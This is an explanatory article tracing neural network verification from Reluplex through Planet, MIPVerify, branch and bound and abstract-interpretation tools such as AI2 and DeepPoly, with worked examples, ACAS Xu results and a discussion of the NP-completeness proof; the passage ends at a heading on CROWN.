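# Reluplex and its rivals: how neural network verification developed

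## What did Reluplex do that earlier verifiers could not?

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given range, or finding an input on which it does not. Testing cannot give such a proof, because a test suite covers finitely many inputs and the range usually contains infinitely many. Five researchers at Stanford University presented the verifier Reluplex in 2017. Its name combines "ReLU", a very common component of neural networks, with "simplex", a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, which they estimated were about ten times the size of the largest networks verified before.

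The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. ACAS Xu tells an aircraft whether to turn away from an intruder. In the lecture slides *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, Katz (2018) describes its logic as too complex to write by hand. The developers had instead built a lookup table from sensor readings to advisories, but the table took up more than 2 GB, a worry for certified avionics hardware. The 45 small networks could replace it in under 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until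 the aircraft lose vertical separation. Certifiers of earlier systems had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests do not show what a network does between the simulated points.

### What a verifier has to decide

Each hidden unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which is the only nonlinear step in the network. The ReLU is active when x is positive and outputs x, and it is inactive when x is negative and outputs 0.

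A property is a claim that every input in a given region leads to an output satisfying given linear conditions. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires that the network not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone at speed. A verifier searches for a violation, which here is an input in that region for which "clear of conflict" scores lowest. SAT (satisfiable) means that the verifier found a violation, and UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds.

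A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the property is true.

### Verification before 2017

Pulina and Tacchella (2010) made the earliest serious attempt in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks used a smooth S-shaped activation function, which no solver could handle exactly, so they covered the curve with boxes of width p and passed this approximation to an existing constraint solver. If the approximate network was safe, so was the real one. If the solver found a violation that did not occur in the real network, they shrank p and tried again.

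Their test network had three hidden neurons and predicted the position of a robot arm from its joint angles. They proved that its output stayed within ±0.575 metres, although every training example lay within ±0.35. More precise checks took much longer. One check took 0.13 seconds with p at 0.5, about 30 seconds at 0.05, and some 27 hours at 0.005. Two years later, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2012) evaluated the leading SMT solvers on such problems. SMT solvers decide logical formulas containing arithmetic by combining a search over true/false choices with a specialised arithmetic solver. Katz and colleagues put the limit of this line of work at networks with 20 hidden nodes.

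In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) asked how far an image lies from the nearest adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that a ReLU network misclassifies. A ReLU network is linear wherever no ReLU changes state, so they searched only the region around the image where every ReLU keeps the state it has at that image. This reduced the problem to a linear program, which solvers handle quickly, and the method scaled to a 23-layer image classifier. But the method misses any adversarial example outside that region, so its result is an estimate of robustness and cannot prove that adversarial examples are absent.

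A third group, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, handled large networks by replacing the continuous neighbourhood of an image with a finite set of points. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), they searched this set exhaustively, layer by layer, with the SMT solver Z3. They ran the tool on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of colour images in 1,000 classes, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists the large classifier VGG16 among the networks it can handle. The search is complete only if the points are so close together that the class cannot change undetected between neighbours. That is a fair assumption for pixels, which take whole-number values, but it is harder to defend deeper in the network. The method also assumes that each layer's values are surrounded by a region that a human would put in a single class. Lindsey Kuper,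 a researcher at Intel Labs, wrote in *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (2016) that people can hardly judge whether two vectors of hidden values are close.

So the ACAS Xu networks were far from the largest that anyone had analysed. Reluplex handled larger networks than Pulina and Tacchella, who had reached 20 nodes. Unlike Bastani and colleagues' method, it could handle regions in which ReLUs switch state, and unlike Huang and colleagues' method, it covered every point in a continuous region.

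### Why the problem is hard

Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network linear, so the query becomes a single linear program. With n ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ ways to fix the states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An SMT solver that treats each ReLU as an either/or choice may have to check these cases one by one, and Katz and colleagues report that this happens in practice.

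They also argued that even a cleverer method would probably not avoid the blow-up in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues turn the formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

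1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The ReLU keeps the value at exactly 1 when two or three entries are true. The last layer adds up the clauses. With n clauses, the output can reach n exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

There is a catch, which is that network inputs are real numbers and need not be 0 or 1. To force each input close to one or the other, Katz and colleagues added a small component computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a tiny ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that this requirement excludes nothing: every x between 0 and 1 meets it. The damage is easy to see by setting all inputs to ½. Every entry in every clause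 is then ½, the three entries sum to 1.5, each clause outputs 1, and the network reports even an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable. Their replacement computes

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring an output of 0 makes the reduction work.

Sälzer and Lange found a second gap, in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used a violating input as the certificate, but did not show that one of polynomial size exists whenever the property is violated. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of ReLU states, which reduces the problem to a linear program solvable in polynomial time. In an expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they derived the missing size bound from the same construction. They note that an extended version of the Reluplex paper had meanwhile fixed the NP-hardness proof in a different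 way, but not the proof of membership in NP.

The theorem therefore holds, and Sälzer and Lange strengthened it by showing that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs rather than the size of the input space.

### How Reluplex searches

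Reluplex builds on simplex, which looks for a solution to a set of linear equations in which each variable has a lower and an upper bound. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations, but some may be out of bounds. It can change some variables directly, and the equations determine the rest, called basic variables. To repair a basic variable, simplex rewrites the equations so that this variable trades places with one that can change without leaving its bounds (a "pivot"), and then adjusts the repaired variable directly. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable can change to correct it, the system has no solution.

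Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU with two variables, its input b and its output f. Linear equations relate b to the previous layer and f to the next. The condition f = max(0, b) is not linear, so it stays outside these equations. Reluplex allows the condition to be violated temporarily and repairs it in a later step, much as simplex does with bounds. The repair sets either f to max(0, b) or b to f.

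The Reluplex paper's worked example has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. The ReLU inputs are b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, and the output is the sum of the ReLU outputs, y = f₁ + f₂. The query is whether an input in [0, 1] can give an output in [0.5, 1]. The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, but by these equations it is the absolute value of the input, which is the same on [0, 1]. All variables start at 0.

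| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

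(Reluplex actually measures the mismatch in each equation with an extra variable whose bounds are both 0, so a mismatch counts as one more bound violation.) The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as the witness. Only one ReLU pair was violated, and Reluplex repaired it with one update, without having to consider the active and inactive cases separately.

In larger networks, repairing one pair can break another, and the repairs could go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits on its ReLU when the count reaches five, a threshold the team chose by experiment. A split creates two subproblems, one with b ≥ 0 (active) and one with b ≤ 0 (inactive), and that ReLU is linear in each. The method is complete because splitting every ReLU leaves a finite set of linear programs. Until a ReLU is split, the linear constraints only loosely relate its b and f, a weakness that other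 tools would address.

Reluplex never has to split on many of the ReLUs, because tighter bounds first fix them as active or inactive. Suppose the equations contain b = 2u − 3v, with u between 1 and 2 and v between 0 and 0.5. Then b lies between 0.5 and 4, so the ReLU is active in every possible solution and the search can drop the inactive case. In the two-neuron example, such reasoning would have fixed both ReLUs at the outset, since b₁ cannot be negative and b₂ cannot be positive. Simplex solvers usually tighten bounds this way sparingly because it takes time. Katz and colleagues found it worth the time, because after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often fixed all the rest. When the bounds on a variable contradict each other, Reluplex also traces the contradiction to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, Reluplex abandons the sixth, seventh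 and eighth at once.

Earlier researchers had mostly used existing SMT solvers as black boxes. In *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), Kuper credited the Stanford team's success to its willingness to change the solver's internals. Kuper had a stake in the project, which Kuper's group at Intel sponsored, but the team's first experiment gives the claim some support.

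### The 2017 results

That experiment compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. For each query, a solver had four hours to determine whether a certain output could reach a certain value. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds and the other in 93. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the only queries on which it had to split the problem into cases.

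All eight queries in the comparison were satisfiable, so it only measured how fast the tools find an example, not how well they prove that none exists. The team could have computed separate bounds for each ReLU but gave Gurobi an encoding with the same very large constant for all of them, so Gurobi's five timeouts are weak evidence against similar optimisers.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex mainly on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers. They checked some properties on most of the 45 networks and others on only one. The table gives seven of the ten properties, with times summed over the networks.

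| Property | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | Proved on 41 networks; timeout on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | Violated on 35 networks; proved on 1 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on all 42 tested | 7.8 hours |
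| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 network | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 network | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated on 1 network | 11 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 property-network pairs across all ten properties, proving the property in 130 and finding a counterexample in 36. It searched far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases. Property 3, for example, needed 52,080 splits in total, an average of 1,240 per network. Reluplex could not settle property 7 because that property's input region is nearly the whole input space.

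The counterexample to property 8 was the most useful of the 36. It was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and it confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations. The team planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 were harmless. They arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the developers judged acceptable even when the intruder is far away.

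Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, meaning that changing each input by at most δ from a given point does not alter the advisory. Proofs took much longer as δ grew: one of their five test points took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. Proving robustness at all inputs at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and they could do it only for small networks.

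Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the program uses rounded floating-point arithmetic. A query on a large network can take millions of pivots, and exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. The program measures the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds the equations from the originals if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶; most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. The team acknowledges that these safeguards do not guarantee soundness for the program as built, a reservation that applies to all its proofs. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the input that Reluplex returns, but the 2017 program offers no such check for an UNSAT answer.

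## How did Planet and MIPVerify solve the same problem?

The Reluplex preprint appeared in February 2017, and two other complete verifiers followed within the year. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented Planet in May, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released the first version of its MIPVerify paper in November. Like Reluplex, both tools search for a violation, but they approximate an undecided ReLU more closely.

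Ehlers points out that Reluplex does not support MaxPool units, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image classifiers. Planet handles them directly. Reluplex users can rewrite MaxPool units as ReLUs, because max(x, y) = max(0, x − y) + y, but this makes the network larger.

### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that allows all of the network's real behaviours and possibly some that the network cannot produce. As with Pulina and Tacchella's boxes, if the relaxation contains no violation, the property holds, but a violation in the relaxation may not occur in the real network.

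Take a ReLU with input c and output d, where c lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Until Reluplex splits on this ReLU, it requires only that d is at least 0, at least c and at most u. Planet has a stricter upper limit:

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

The last constraint is the line from the point where c = l and d = 0 to the point where c = d = u. Together the three constraints enclose a triangle, so *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls this the triangle relaxation. No set of linear constraints on c and d alone can be tighter without excluding values that the ReLU can produce.

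A small network from Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, shows the difference. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, and it computes

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), y = −a − b.

The task is to prove that y always exceeds −5. Both ReLU inputs range from −4 to 4. Reluplex's relaxation lets a and b reach 4 at the same time, which gives only y ≥ −8, so Reluplex needs to split on whether a is active. If a is inactive, then a = 0 and b is at most 4. If a is active, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so b = 0 and a is at most 4. In both cases y ≥ −4, which proves the property.

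The triangle relaxation needs no split. With l = −4 and u = 4, it gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. The inputs cancel when the two limits are added, which leaves a + b ≤ 4 and therefore y ≥ −4. This is also the exact minimum, since x₁ = x₂ = 2 gives y = −4. (Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, an extended version of the paper, print −3 as the triangle's lower bound, which that input rules out.)

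The triangle's accuracy depends on the bounds l and u. Planet first computes rough bounds by interval arithmetic, which passes the input ranges through the network layer by layer and assumes the worst case at each unit. It then solves linear programs for the smallest and largest value of each unit, given all the triangles and the query. The new bounds give smaller triangles, which may improve the bounds further, so Planet repeats the process until the improvement becomes small.

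### How Planet searches

Planet searches over the ReLU states, whereas Reluplex repairs the values of variables. Planet represents each state as a true/false variable and leaves the choices to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false assignments satisfying a logical formula. Before each new choice, a linear program checks whether the states chosen so far are compatible with the triangles for the remaining ReLUs. If they are not, the SAT solver backtracks. Once the SAT solver has fixed every state, the linear program describes the network exactly, so any solution is a real violation.

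After a failed check, Planet adds a conflict clause, a rule that forbids the combination of states that failed. A clause that lists 40 states excludes very few combinations, but if two of those states already contradict each other, a clause with just those two excludes a quarter of all combinations. To find short clauses, Ehlers lets the linear program violate the chosen states and minimises the total violation. Planet then strictly enforces the state with the largest violation and solves again, repeating this until no solution remains. The strictly enforced states are enough to cause the conflict, so only they go into the clause.

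Planet also looks for states that follow from earlier choices. In one of Ehlers's examples, a MaxPool unit receives the outputs of two ReLUs, and the second is always at least 0.1. If the SAT solver makes the first ReLU inactive, its output is 0, so the MaxPool unit must output the second ReLU's value. Planet finds such consequences by propagating bounds through the network, which is much faster than solving a linear program.

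Ehlers tested Planet on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. For each of 100 examples, Planet had to find how far the six inputs could change without altering the prediction, which produced 500 queries. The SMT solver Yices and the optimiser Gurobi were too slow for practical use on their own. When Ehlers added Planet's relaxation to their input, Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was usually a little faster. Much of Planet's advantage therefore came from the relaxation, which any solver could use, and less came from its specialised search. Planet was also at a disadvantage because it used GLPK, a free linear-programming solver much less optimised than Gurobi.

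The second test used a classifier of handwritten digits with 1,341 nodes. That sounds much larger than an ACAS Xu network, but only 18 of the nodes were ReLUs and 48 were MaxPool units. The results were mixed:

| Query | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find an image that scores as a "2" by a margin of 20 | Found | 4 min 25 s |
| The same, margin 30 | Found | 32 min 35 s |
| The same, margin 35 | Timeout | 4 hours |
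| The same, margin 50 | Proved that none exists | 4 min 41 s |
| Turn a given "3" into a "4", changing pixels by up to 8% | Proved impossible | 1 min 47 s |
| The same, up to 12% | Timeout | 4 hours |

The hard queries were those near the boundary between possible and impossible. Network size was also a problem, so Ehlers simplified a standard digit-recognition network for this test. Computing a single bound in the original took more than 30 minutes.

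### MIPVerify: leaving the search to an optimiser

Gurobi's good showing with the triangle relaxation suggests a simpler design: describe the network well and let a commercial optimiser do the searching. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, took this approach with MIPVerify. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. MIPVerify uses one such variable, s, for each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be positive or negative within the region being checked. The constraints are

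d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u·s, d ≤ c − l(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1.

If s = 0, the constraints force d to 0 and allow only c ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive. If s = 1, they force d = c, so the ReLU is active. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe exactly Planet's triangle. The optimiser can therefore start from the triangle relaxation and make it exact by fixing each s at 0 or 1. In the worked example, it finds the exact minimum of −4.

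Many earlier encodings, including the one the Reluplex team gave Gurobi, used one large constant in place of both u and −l. With a constant of 1,000, the relaxation of the worked example would show only that y ≥ −1,000, so the optimiser would have to split.

Good bounds take time to compute, so MIPVerify tightens them progressively. It starts with interval arithmetic. If this shows that a ReLU is always active or always inactive, the ReLU needs no whole-number variable, and a better bound would not improve the encoding. MIPVerify solves the slower linear programs only for the ReLUs that are still undecided.

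To measure how much each idea contributed, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. The full method averaged 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds without progressive tightening. Computing the bounds for all possible images, instead of only those near the image being checked, raised the average to 58 seconds. Replacing the separate limits l and u with a single constant for each ReLU raised it to 4,598 seconds. These tests also served as an indirect comparison with four earlier mixed-integer verifiers, whose code was not public.

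The 2019 revision of the paper reports results for networks of up to 107,496 ReLUs, more than 300 times as many as in an ACAS Xu network. All of these results concern whether a small change to an image's pixels could make the network misclassify the image.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| Digits, small convolutional, trained with a provable error bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
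| Digits, same design, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Digits, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Colour images (CIFAR-10), residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

The smallest network took the longest to verify. The total number of ReLUs matters less for verification time than the number that are unstable, and under 2% were unstable in the largest network. Time also depended on how many wrong classes MIPVerify could rule out from the bounds alone, which was none for the smallest network and about seven of the nine for the largest. All five networks had been trained to resist small input changes, which tends to leave few ReLUs unstable. The largest also misclassified 73% of unaltered test images, so the result does not show that MIPVerify could handle an accurate classifier of that size.

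MIPVerify checked the small convolutional network trained with a provable bound, allowing each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by up to 0.1. It found a misclassified input for 4.38% of the test images and proved the network robust on the rest. A strong attack had found failures for only 4.11%, and the best earlier proof method had shown only that the failure rate was at most 5.82%. No one had determined the exact rate for a digit classifier before.

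Tjeng and colleagues also report that MIPVerify is 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that leads to a chosen wrong class. The comparison used digit networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units each, and the Reluplex times came from another group's paper. The solver accounts for some of the gap. On the 4,804-ReLU classifier, MIPVerify took ten times as long with GLPK, which Reluplex uses, as with Gurobi.

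### One framework for all three

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, despite their different origins, are both forms of branch and bound. This method splits a problem into cases, computes a bound on the output in each, and discards the cases that cannot contain a violation. In the worked example, the verifier discards any case in which it can prove that y stays above −5. If it finds an input in a remaining case for which y is −5 or below, it returns that input as a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it splits the case again. Mixed-integer optimisers such as Gurobi work in much the same way.

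Reluplex splits on the ReLUs it has repaired most often, bounds each case with a loose relaxation, and uses its repairs to search for counterexamples. Planet makes the same kind of split and has a tighter relaxation, but it has no special rule for choosing the next ReLU. It also has no quick way to find a counterexample, so it reports a violation only after it has assigned a state to every ReLU.

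Bunel and colleagues used the framework to build new verifiers and tested them on 188 ACAS Xu properties. Reluplex was the best of the existing tools, settling 79.26% of the properties within the two-hour limit. Their BaBSB verifier settled 98.40% within one hour and reached Reluplex's score in about a hundredth of the time. Planet found none of the counterexamples. No mixed-integer verifier was publicly available at the time, so they tested their own version, which used Planet's bounds, rather than MIPVerify. The scores are now dated, but the reasons for the gap shaped later tools.

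One reason was that BaBSB recomputes its bounds after each split. Planet computes l and u for the whole region at the start and keeps the same triangles, except where it fixes a state. In the worked example, restricting x₁ to the half between 0 and 2 narrows the input range of a from −4 to 4 down to −2 to 4, and the triangle's greatest error, at c = 0, falls from 2 to 1.33. In a deep network, smaller errors in one layer also tighten the bounds in the next. Bunel and colleagues tested this with a variant that split on ReLUs and used triangles, as Planet does, but recomputed the bounds after each split. It did much better than Planet.

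The other reason was the choice of splits. BaBSB divides the range of one input in half instead of fixing a ReLU. It makes a quick, rough estimate of how much each possible split would improve the bound, and picks the best. On a sample of 20 properties, a version that always halved the widest range examined about ten times as many cases. Without the estimates, splitting on inputs did about as well as splitting on ReLUs, so splitting on inputs was not itself the advantage.

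Each case took BaBSB 1.81 seconds on average, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but BaBSB needed far fewer cases. The running times are not directly comparable, because Reluplex and Planet used GLPK and the new tools used Gurobi. But the number of cases does not depend on the solver's speed, and it supports the same explanation.

The 2019 version added digit classifiers with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, where the ranking changed. Reluplex and Planet timed out at 100 seconds on all the simpler properties. BaBSB also did poorly, because an image has 784 inputs and halving the range of one pixel achieves little. BaBSR, a new variant that estimates which ReLU to split on, had the best results overall. On another set of small artificial networks, where every property holds, Reluplex wrongly reported several violations.

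By 2020, branch and bound was widely adopted, according to *Fast and Complete*, and linear programs based on Planet's triangles were a typical way to compute the bounds. Solving these linear programs was the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. Bunel and colleagues needed 0.17 seconds for each one on the smaller digit classifier and several seconds on the larger, which limited how many cases their tools could examine in the hour allowed for each property.

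## Why did complete and incomplete verification separate, and how were they combined?

A verifier can avoid the linear programs that slowed down Bunel and colleagues' tools by skipping the search and computing only a quick bound on the output. If the bound proves the property, the result is as reliable as a complete verifier's. Otherwise, the verifier returns "unknown".

Take a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, with

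s = x₁ + x₂, a = max(0, s), b = max(0, s − 1), y = a − b.

The task is to prove that y always exceeds −1. This is true because y is 0 when s is negative, equals s when s is between 0 and 1, and is 1 when s is larger. But interval arithmetic only bounds a between 0 and 4 and b between 0 and 3, which gives y ≥ −3. Reaching −3 would require a = 0 and b = 3 at the same time, but a = 0 requires s ≤ 0 and b = 3 requires s = 4.

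In exchange for such failures, incomplete methods can handle much larger networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that complete methods generally need several hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, whereas incomplete methods need at most a few minutes for networks with thousands. For a network with l layers of w ReLUs, *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) gives a running time that grows with 2^(lw) for complete methods and with lw³ for several common relaxations. It also cites a proof that better design cannot remove the trade-off entirely: unless NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the input change that a complete method could certify.

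### How the labels became standard

Both kinds of method existed before researchers called them complete and incomplete. Bunel and colleagues left "over-approximation methods that potentially lead to undecidable properties", including Pulina and Tacchella's, out of their comparison because such methods "do not provide formal guarantees". That is too harsh on sound methods, because their proofs hold even though they cannot guarantee an answer. Bunel and colleagues made the same division as later authors but did not yet use the names.

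The 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues defines completeness and includes a table of which methods are complete, but it groups the methods by technique (reachability, optimisation and search). Li and colleagues made "complete vs. incomplete" the first level of their taxonomy, and Urban and Miné divided neural network verifiers the same way. So around 2020, about three years after Reluplex, the labels became a standard way to organise the field.

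### AI2: pushing a whole set through the network

The best-known early incomplete verifiers came from ETH Zurich. They use abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on a simple shape containing all possible values instead of on one value at a time. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied it to neural networks in *AI2*, mainly with shapes called zonotopes.

A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which lies between −1 and 1. One of their examples has two values:

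x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

The expressions for x₁ and x₂ both contain ε₁, so the zonotope captures the fact that they partly rise and fall together. Weighted sums of them can be written exactly in the same form. For example, 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which lies between −2 and 2. Separate intervals for x₁ and x₂ would give −3 to 3.

AI2 loses accuracy at the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input can have either sign, AI2 cuts the zonotope at zero, sets the value to 0 in the negative part, and encloses both parts in a new zonotope, which usually contains some values that the network cannot produce. AI2 can also keep several zonotopes instead of merging them, which is more accurate but slower. At the output, it checks whether every point in the final shape satisfies the property.

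Gehr and colleagues tested whether brightening some pixels of an image could change its class. They used ten images per dataset and six limits on the brightening, giving 60 properties for each dataset. AI2 handled convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, taking at most 1.5 minutes per property on the digit network and an hour on the CIFAR-10 network. On a fully connected digit network with 1,800 neurons, it proved 11 of the 60 properties when it used intervals as its shapes and 43 when it used zonotopes. General polyhedra would have been more accurate still, but took several days even on the smallest networks.

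Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex on the fully connected digit networks, with a limit of one hour per property. On networks with up to 600 neurons, the two tools proved roughly the same properties. AI2 proved 57 of the 60 properties on a network with 1,200 neurons and 45 on one with 1,800, while Reluplex proved 3 and none. When the researchers removed the time limit and gave Reluplex properties that AI2 had already proved, it often ran for more than 24 hours. Unlike AI2, which cannot find counterexamples, Reluplex found some on the largest network.

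These properties suited AI2, because each covers a small region around one image and many of them hold. The ACAS Xu properties cover much wider regions, where relaxations are less accurate. According to Urban and Miné, a later ETH tool had to split the input region into 6,300 pieces to prove one hard ACAS Xu property.

### From AI2 to ERAN

ETH's next four methods, DeepZ, DeepPoly, RefineZono and kPoly, are part of the tool ERAN. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ kept AI2's zonotopes but replaced its general-purpose cutting and merging with an approximation designed for ReLUs. It also handles two smooth activation functions. Because it accounts for rounding errors, its proofs, unlike Reluplex's, hold for floating-point arithmetic.

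*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which replaces zonotopes with a lower and an upper linear bound on each value, written in terms of earlier values. To find a value's range, DeepPoly substitutes these bounds backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain.

In the example, a lower bound on y = a − b requires a lower bound on a and an upper bound on b. The input of b lies between −5 and 3, so the top edge of Planet's triangle gives b ≤ 3(s + 4)/8. The triangle for a has two lower edges, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ s, but DeepPoly keeps only one, because the number of combinations could otherwise grow exponentially during the substitution. It keeps the edge that leaves the smaller area between the bounds, or a ≥ 0 if they tie, as they do here. Substituting both bounds gives y ≥ −3(s + 4)/8, which falls to −3 at s = 4, no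 better than the bound from intervals.

On real networks it usually did better than the earlier tools. With each pixel allowed to change by 0.01, it proved 69% of the properties of a digit network with 1,810 hidden units, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and was up to four times faster. On large convolutional networks it was slower than DeepZ, and its advantage appeared mainly when the allowed change was large:

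| Network | Hidden units | Allowed change per pixel | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | Average time, DeepZ | Average time, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, large | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| Digits, large | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| Digits, largest | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, large | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

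The networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which makes robustness easier to prove, so the percentages would be lower for ordinary networks of the same size. Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with AI2 and two other incomplete tools, but not with Reluplex.

RefineZono, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues' *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), combined the approximation used in incomplete verification with the exact solving used in complete verification. According to Urban and Miné, it computes bounds with a mixed-integer solver in the first few layers, with linear programs in the next few, and with zonotopes alone in the rest. If the result is inconclusive, it can pass all these bounds to a mixed-integer solver, which makes the method complete. This was faster than MIPVerify on a digit-recognition network with 150 neurons.

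kPoly deals with a different source of error. Even with both lower edges of the triangle, the best bound in the example is y ≥ −1.5, because at s = 0 the triangles allow a = 0 and b = 1.5. This is as far as one can get by approximating each ReLU separately. kPoly approximates small groups of ReLUs together. In the example, the tightest joint relaxation of a and b would show that y ≥ 0 without any search. Urban and Miné report that kPoly was more accurate than DeepPoly and RefineZono on networks with up to 107,496 neurons, taking under eight minutes on average.

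### CROWN and adjustable slopes

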